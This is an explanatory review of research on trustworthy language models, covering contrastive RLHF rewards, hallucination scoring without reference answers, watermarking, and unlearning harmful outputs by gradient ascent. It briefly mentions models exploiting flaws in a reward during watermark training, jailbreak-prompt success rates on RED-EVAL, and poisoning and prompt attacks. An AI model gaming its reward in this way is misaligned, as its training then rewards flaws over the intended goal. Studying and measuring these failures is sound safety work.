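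COMPAS is the more realistic test. All three of its proxies predicted race from names, so their mistakes were probably related, which may explain part of the remaining error. On CelebA, the researchers added random noise to one real proxy and simulated the other two, which made the independence assumption much easier to satisfy.

"Preferable" in the title refers to privacy. An accurate guess at someone's race is itself sensitive information, even if it is used only to check fairness. A weak proxy reveals little about any one person, but its errors can still be corrected across a large group. Randomly flipping 40% of the CelebA guesses gives differential privacy with ε = 0.41. An average accuracy of 69% gives no such guarantee, because a proxy based on names may reveal some people's race with near certainty. Zhu and colleagues recommend adding noise in that case.

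### A survey of trustworthy language models

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy LLMs*, turned to the question of what developers should test before they release a language model. Yao is second of nine authors. They divided trustworthiness into seven categories and 29 sub-categories:

| Category | Problems it covers |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Misinformation, hallucination, inconsistency, miscalibration, sycophancy |
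| Safety | Violence, unlawful conduct, harms to minors, adult content, mental health issues, privacy violation |
| Fairness | Injustice, stereotype bias, preference bias, unequal performance between groups |
| Resistance to misuse | Propaganda, cyberattacks, social engineering, leaking copyrighted content |
| Explainability and reasoning | Lack of interpretability, limited logical reasoning, limited causal reasoning |
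| Social norms | Toxicity, unawareness of emotions, cultural insensitivity |
| Robustness | Prompt attacks, changes in the data or setting, effects of interventions, poisoning attacks |

Liu and colleagues then tested several widely used models on eight of the sub-categories. More aligned models generally did better overall, but the benefit varied between categories. This comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment, because models from different developers also differ in size and training data.

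Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested how RLHF with general-purpose preference data affects toxicity, stereotypes, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. They found that it did not reliably improve results in these areas and often made them worse. Another review, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), repeated earlier tests and found that GPT-4 and other prominent models met more of the criteria. The findings are compatible, since a newer model can improve for many reasons besides RLHF.

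The 2023 scores are outdated, but the categories are still used. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026) page lists them as the 30th framework in its catalogue of AI risks.

### Contrastive rewards for RLHF

RLHF depends on a reward model that often makes mistakes, partly because the human comparisons used to train it are inconsistent. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging each response against what the language model could already do. Yao is third of six authors.

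The method adds two steps to ordinary RLHF:

1. Before reinforcement learning starts, the fine-tuned model writes k responses to every training prompt. The reward model scores them, and the developers store the average score for each prompt.
2. During reinforcement learning, the program subtracts that average from the score of each new response.

The new reward for response y to prompt x is

r(x, y) − (1/k) · Σ r(x, y_base,j)

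where y_base,1 to y_base,k are the stored responses. Suppose the old responses to an easy prompt averaged 6 and the new one scores 6.5. On a harder prompt, the old ones averaged 1 and the new one scores 3. Ordinary RLHF gives the easy prompt the larger reward. The contrastive rewards are 0.5 and 2, so the larger one goes to the larger improvement.

Subtracting a fixed number for each prompt doesn't change which response to that prompt is best. It changes how training proceeds, mainly by making the updates less noisy, and similar baselines have a long history in reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues also give a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1, which they use to argue that the method gives less weight to prompts where the reward model is unreliable:

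average difference = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(the two rewards differ) · (2P(good) − 1)

c₀ and c₁ are the reward model's error rates on bad and good responses, and P(good) is the chance that a new response is truly good. The formula can't be right in general. Suppose the reward model makes no mistakes, and new and old responses are each good 80% of the time, independently. The average difference must be zero, but the formula gives 0.32 × 0.6, or about 0.19. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments.

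#### Results

The main experiments used Llama 7B, a small open model from Meta. GPT-4 compared pairs of responses, and three people judged the pairs it rated as ties or judged differently when the order was reversed. Against ordinary RLHF, the contrastive version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 28 percentage points on summaries, 17.7 on harmlessness and 6.1 on a separate set of safety prompts. These numbers need some caution because the lead on helpfulness is 23 points in one table and 18.5 in another, and the percentages for summaries add up to 103.

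Automatic scoring gave mixed results. PairRM, an outside reward model, scored the contrastive version higher in 76% to 77% of comparisons on the two dialogue datasets. UltraRM, another outside reward model, did so in 54.4% and 51.8%, and with 500 prompts, 51.8% is hard to distinguish from chance. The contrastive version's lead on summaries was 3 points with one stored response per prompt and 28 points with five.

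Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison on another small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the contrastive version scored 6.90, almost the same as ordinary RLHF's 6.88. The gain was much clearer on RED-EVAL, a set of prompts designed to get harmful answers. These prompts worked 4.3% of the time against the contrastive version, 11.6% against ordinary RLHF and 47.2% against the original model.

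#### Two other uses of reinforcement learning

In *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Xiaojun Xu, Yao and Liu used RLHF to put a hidden statistical mark in a model's text. A detector serves as the reward model, and training alternates between improving the detector and teaching the language model to write text the detector can identify. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025), An, Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a different kind of watermark, which makes certain words more likely. They found that conflicting goals, such as text quality and resistance to removal, can make training unstable, and that a model may exploit flaws in the reward.

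Yao was also fifth of 13 authors on the two-player alignment paper by Rui Zheng and colleagues, in which one model learns to write varied prompts that expose a second model's weaknesses, and the second learns to answer those prompts safely. The experiments mainly covered safety.

### Measuring hallucination without correct answers

A hallucination is a false answer that sounds convincing. Measuring how often a language model hallucinates normally requires reference answers written by people, which are expensive and sometimes wrong. *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses other language models instead, in a method called FEWL (Factualness Evaluations via Weighting LLMs). Yao is the second of the paper's six authors.

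One way to test an answer is to ask several reference models the same question and see whether they agree with it. Some models are more reliable on a topic than others, and it is hard to tell which without a correct answer, so Wei and colleagues check how well each one avoids answers that are known to be wrong.

#### How the score works

Take the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. A language model first writes a deliberately wrong answer, that they are poisonous, and then a corrected version, that they pose no threat of poisoning. It can produce several such pairs. The expertise of reference model i is

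rᵢ = (highest similarity to a corrected answer) − (highest similarity to a wrong answer)

where similarity is a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. The program turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

λᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rₖ)

A model with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 has an expertise of 0.3, and a model with similarities of 0.4 and 0.9 has an expertise of −0.5. Their weights are 0.69 and 0.31.

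The next step is a penalty for vague answers. A model that knows little about colour might answer "red, green and blue" to a question about screens and also to one about traditional paint, where the answer is red, yellow and blue. FEWL therefore finds similar questions and subtracts points if the answer under test resembles the reference models' answers to them. For N reference models, the full score is

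(1/N) · Σ ½ [ tanh(λᵢ · Aᵢ) − tanh(Bᵢ) ]

Aᵢ is the similarity between the tested answer and model i's answer to the same question. Bᵢ is the tested answer's average similarity to model i's answers to the neighbouring questions. The tanh function limits the effect of large values. A higher score means fewer signs of hallucination.

The method can't detect a mistake that all the reference models share. It also depends on the similarity measure being sensitive to small but important differences, such as the word "not".

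#### Results

Wei and colleagues tested FEWL on 940 questions from CHALE, a dataset with correct, partly wrong and hallucinated answers. The table shows how often each method scored the correct answer above the hallucinated one, where chance is 50%.

| Reference model | One answer, no weights or penalty | FEWL |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 51.75% | 58.70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.89% | 70.36% |
| GPT-4 | 65.88% | 73.18% |

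FEWL with GPT-3.5 did better than a single answer from GPT-4. With GPT-4, weighting every reference answer equally lowered the result to 69.86%, while weights based on the true labels raised it only to 73.45%, so the estimated weights were nearly as good as they could be. To save time, the researchers took several answers from one model, so this test doesn't show how well FEWL chooses between different models.

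They also fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a small open model, on the highest-scoring answers to questions from Truthful-QA, which covers common misconceptions. With GPT-4 as the reference, the fine-tuned model's answers beat the original model's 71.58% of the time. Training on answers chosen by the simpler method gave 66.67%, and using the true labels gave 76.40%. GPT-4 also judged the comparisons and may have favoured answers it had helped to select. The method's main attraction was its low cost of less than $0.30 for 1,000 examples, compared with more than $16 an hour for a human evaluator.

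Detecting hallucinations without correct answers to check against remained difficult a year later. Average F-scores for the versions of *HalluCounter* (2025), another method of this kind, ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 on one of its test sets. Newer models hallucinate less, with GPT-5 ahead of Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 in the *aiXamine* (2026) tests. But many models that gave consistent answers did less well on tests of factual accuracy, so agreement among a model's answers is weak evidence that they are true.

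## Unlearning harmful behaviour in language models

Machine unlearning originally meant deleting data from a trained model. If people withdraw their records, the model should end up as though it had never trained on them. The exact method is to retrain from scratch without those records. That takes far too much computation for a large language model, so researchers look for approximations that need less.

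In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao and colleagues start with a "forget set" of prompts and unwanted responses, and try to make the model's answers to those prompts as different as possible from the unwanted ones. The examples can represent a general problem, such as harmful advice, and need not come from the model's training data. The change should also carry over to similar prompts outside the set, leave answers to ordinary prompts unchanged and require much less computation than retraining.

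### Why start with bad examples

The method is meant for developers with little money or computing power. Bad responses are cheaper to collect than the good ones RLHF needs, because users report them and testers can find more by provoking the model, which is easy to automate. Yao and colleagues argue that such a developer should stop the bad outputs first, since one harmful answer can destroy a user's trust no matter how many good answers the model has given. They assume that the developer has no examples of good answers to harmful prompts and no other model to write them, so they count an irrelevant or unreadable reply to a harmful prompt as a success.

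The order of priorities is reasonable, but the assumption about good answers is stricter than necessary. A developer can write one polite refusal and use it for every harmful prompt, as Yao and colleagues do in a later experiment. Their argument also leaves out the drawback of giving nonsense to someone whose harmless question resembles a harmful one.

### The update rule

Each training step combines three losses:

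θ_new = θ − ε₁ · ∇L_fgt − ε₂ · ∇L_rdn − ε₃ · ∇L_nor

ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set the weight of each loss. If L(x, y) is the ordinary prediction loss for response y to prompt x, the three losses are

L_fgt = − sum of L(x, y) over the forget set

L_rdn = sum over forget-set prompts of the average L(x, random response)

L_nor = sum of KL(original model ‖ current model) over the normal data

The minus sign in L_fgt produces gradient ascent on the unwanted responses. L_rdn, the random mismatch loss, trains the model to answer forget-set prompts with unrelated text, which can come from a set of harmless examples called the normal data. L(x, y) covers only the response tokens, because including the prompt made unlearning much less effective.

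L_nor keeps the model's next-token probabilities on normal data close to those of the original. It uses the KL divergence with the original model first, whereas RLHF normally puts the current model first. This order gives a large penalty wherever the current model assigns a low probability to text to which the original assigned a high one, so the current model has to keep the full range of the original's answers.

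#### A two-word illustration

An invented model with only two possible words, one bad and one harmless, shows what the mismatch loss adds. The model gives each word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the bad word has a probability of 0.99, the slope of its loss with respect to its score is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so an ascent step of size λ lowers the score by only 0.01λ. A mismatch step towards the harmless word lowers it by 0.99λ. Each step raises the harmless word's score by as much as it lowers the bad word's. If λ is 1, ascent reduces the bad word's probability from 0.99 to 0.9898, while mismatch reduces it to 0.932.

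Once the bad word's probability has fallen to 0.01, the ascent step becomes the larger one, lowering the word's score by 0.99λ, compared with 0.01λ for a mismatch step. Gradient ascent is therefore weakest at the start and strongest when there is almost nothing left to forget, which is one reason it can damage the rest of the model.

In an appendix, Yao and colleagues generalise the argument for mismatch. The general version requires the random answer's gradient to point away from the bad answer's. This always happens with a two-word vocabulary but may not with a real one, and they only hope that some random answers will meet this requirement.

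#### Lessons from early trials

In early trials with OPT-1.3B, the loss on harmful examples had passed 60 after about 200 batches of gradient ascent, yet the model still gave harmful answers. This was probably because the loss measures the exact responses in the forget set, while the model can express similar things in other words. The model stopped giving harmful answers only after about 1,000 batches, and by then its answers to ordinary questions had also become nonsense.

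Ordinary training on normal data did not prevent this damage, and the KL term worked better. The format of the normal data also mattered, because if the forget set contained questions and answers but the normal data was book text, the model could learn to react to the format and ignore the content.

### Results on harmful prompts

The main experiment used harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset, as the forget set. The normal data came from Truthful-QA. Yao and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B on 200 prompts from the forget set, 200 unseen harmful prompts and 200 normal ones. They measured the harmful rate, the share of responses that an automatic classifier flagged as harmful.

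Each cell in the table gives the harmful rate on forget-set prompts, then on unseen ones. "Plain GA" is gradient ascent with the KL term but without random mismatch.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on books | Plain GA | GA with mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 47% / 53% | 34.5% / 34.5% | 1% / 3% | 6% / 7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% / 52.5% | 15% / 16% | 1.5% / 4% | 3% / 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54% / 51.5% | 51% / 52.5% | 2% / 1% | 1% / 3% |

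The low rates on unseen prompts show that the unlearning extended beyond individual answers. But all the harmful prompts came from one dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on other kinds of harmful request.

The harmful rate also counts a blank reply as a success, and plain GA mostly produced whitespace or nonsense on harmful prompts. Adding mismatch made the text more varied on OPT-1.3B, but on the two larger models the output was mostly a single repeated character. The improvement on OPT-1.3B may not come from mismatch alone, because that run used a learning rate ten times lower than the plain GA run.

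On normal prompts, an outside reward model scored the mismatch version higher than plain GA for all three models. For Llama 2, the average reward was −3.34 originally, −4.25 after plain GA and −3.44 with mismatch. But mismatch made the two larger models' answers less similar to the originals. These prompts came from Truthful-QA, which also supplied the normal data, so the results are weak evidence about other abilities.

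In the copyright test, Yao and colleagues first trained the models on a Harry Potter book. Unlearning then reduced the share of prompts that drew out the book's text from as much as 81% to 1% or less. In the hallucination test, unlearning lowered the rate of false answers to misleading questions from 45.5–60% to 8.5–15%, mainly because the models stopped giving meaningful answers to them.

### The comparison with RLHF

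According to the published abstract, unlearning achieves "better alignment performance than RLHF" in 2% of the computing time. This claim comes from one experiment on OPT-1.3B. Diversity in the table is the share of distinct tokens in the responses to unseen harmful prompts, and low values usually mean repetition.

| Method | Harmful rate, forget set | Harmful rate, unseen | Diversity | Reward on normal prompts |
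|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 53% | 0.804 | −3.599 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34% | 38% | 0.807 | −2.916 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.876 | −3.212 |
| Plain GA | 1% | 3% | 0.101 | −3.838 |
| GA with mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.818 | −2.982 |
| GA with a refusal template | 1% | 3% | 0.816 | −3.257 |

Unlearning saves a lot of time, but the evidence that it works better than RLHF is weak. On the 200 unseen prompts, plain GA gave 6 harmful replies and RLHF gave 15, but a model that gave only blank replies would have given none. The mismatch version was roughly level with RLHF. It gave 14 harmful replies on the unseen prompts and 12 on the forget set, where RLHF gave 8. RLHF ran mostly on default settings, so more tuning might have improved its results.

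The choice of model also matters, because OPT-1.3B is small and was the only one of the three on which the mismatch version avoided mostly repetitive output. The harm classifier was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so Yao and colleagues expect its judgements to be accurate, which is fair for prompts from that dataset. RLHF used the same data, so the overlap doesn't obviously favour unlearning, but it does limit how far the result applies to harm in general.

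They answer the complaint about nonsense by saying that nobody can expect helpful answers from a method that uses only bad examples, and that RLHF had the advantage of good ones. This is a reasonable defence of unlearning as a way to stop harmful output, but it is less convincing as a defence of the phrase "alignment performance", since alignment normally includes doing what users want.

Yao and colleagues also tried a more practical refusal template, replacing the random responses with "I can't assist it". Harmful response rates matched those of plain gradient ascent, the replies were readable, and the reward on normal prompts was close to RLHF's. This is arguably the paper's most useful result, although they tested it only on OPT-1.3B. They report no test of the template without gradient ascent, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from teaching the model to refuse.

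On their NeurIPS slides, Yao and colleagues use the milder phrase "Comparable performance to RLHF", which fits the mismatch results better. In the conference version of the paper, they add that many later researchers use their method as a baseline. They decline to compare it with the newer methods because, they say, those researchers had already been able to study and build on their work.

### What evaluations should test

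The survey Yao co-wrote, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, sets a higher standard for experiments of this kind. It covers two purposes of unlearning: removing the influence of particular data, which matters for privacy and copyright, and removing an ability, which matters for safety. The survey recommends several checks:

- Compare the model with one that never saw the data. TOFU, a public benchmark, makes this possible by using invented authors. Researchers fine-tune one model on all the fictional biographies and another on only those it should keep.
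- Test difficult cases that the unlearning should cover, such as reworded questions or questions that reach the forgotten material through several facts. Average results can hide failures on these.
- Check whether someone can still tell that a particular example was in the training data. This is called membership inference, and existing versions are unreliable for language models.
- Test closely related knowledge that the model should keep. A model that has unlearned economics might still need econometrics, for example.
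- Report the trade-off between forgetting and general ability, along with the time and memory required.

Yao's unlearning paper includes tests on unseen prompts and running times, but few of the other checks. Yao, Xu and Liu ruled out retraining because of its cost, and membership inference partly because developers often can't see the full training data. Their normal questions were also quite different from the harmful ones, which made the normal answers easier to preserve.

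The earlier paper suggests that large language models have enough capacity to tolerate a method as crude as gradient ascent. In the survey, Yao and his co-authors are more cautious, and warn that the method is sensitive to its settings and can make a model collapse.

### Gradient ascent and newer methods

Gradient ascent remains a common baseline, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) lists it among the most widely adopted unlearning methods. One of its main successors is Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, which appeared in 2024. NPO multiplies the gradient ascent update for each unwanted response by

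2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where r is the response's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a positive setting. At the start r is 1, so the weight is also 1. With β at 1, a response that has become ten times less likely has a weight of only 0.18. The update therefore fades as the model forgets, which corrects the problem in the second half of the two-word example. As *TULIP* (2026) notes, NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

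Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, compared gradient ascent with knowledge editing, which changes what a model says about particular facts. They used editing to replace the answers with refusals. The scores below are for Llama 2 7B and measure word overlap with the correct answer, so a good method scores low on forgotten facts and high on retained facts.

| Method | Facts from pretraining: forgotten / retained | Facts from fine-tuning: forgotten / retained |
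|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained facts | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.25 / 0.80 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.05 / 0.25 |

The version with a KL term is closest to Yao's plain GA. On pretraining facts it destroyed the answers it was supposed to keep, and on fine-tuning facts it forgot very little. Gradient ascent without the KL term did much better on fine-tuning facts and struck a better balance there than either editing method. These experiments removed individual facts and did not include random mismatch, so they don't directly test Yao's method for harmful behaviour. They show how much the outcome can depend on what the model has to forget.

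*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) ranked eight methods using ten measures. SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison, came first. But *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that rankings depend on the scoring. For example, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data does badly when privacy counts towards the total, but ranks higher when it doesn't.

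Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures on 30 models that had seen certain facts and 30 that had not. Word overlap distinguished the two groups with an AUC of only 0.79, so a small difference between methods on this measure means little.

To make forgetting more precise, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, use reinforcement learning with rewards for individual tokens to target particular links between a question and its answer instead of suppressing whole responses. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) returns to the hallucination problem with a method for stopping models from inventing software packages. The method starts from NPO because excessive unlearning can produce gibberish.

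### Removal or suppression

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only when they aim to match a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, because these methods make chosen outputs less likely without guaranteeing that match. In their view, stopping harmful answers is a separate problem because someone has to decide what counts as harmful. For example, a ban on weapon instructions leaves open how much general chemistry a model may explain.

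They also warn against treating the lowest score as the best. A retrained model might still guess part of a forgotten answer. A model that refuses everything would score zero and seem to have forgotten better, even though it behaves less like the retrained model.

Yao's method is not machine unlearning by this definition, but he and his co-authors said they were not trying to match a retrained model. The objection is therefore mainly to the name and what readers may infer from it. The distinction matters most in their copyright example. An author who asks a company to remove a book may want its influence gone, and a model that outputs one repeated character when prompted with the book may still be influenced by it. The distinction matters less in the harmfulness test, where the goal was to suppress the answers.

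Other recent work supports the narrower reading. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, which may leave the knowledge in the weights. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses a stricter standard for facts, requiring that a model also be unable to infer the forgotten fact from its remaining knowledge. Behaviour removed by unlearning can return, and Xu, Du and colleagues recommend repeating the tests over time instead of relying on a single successful result.
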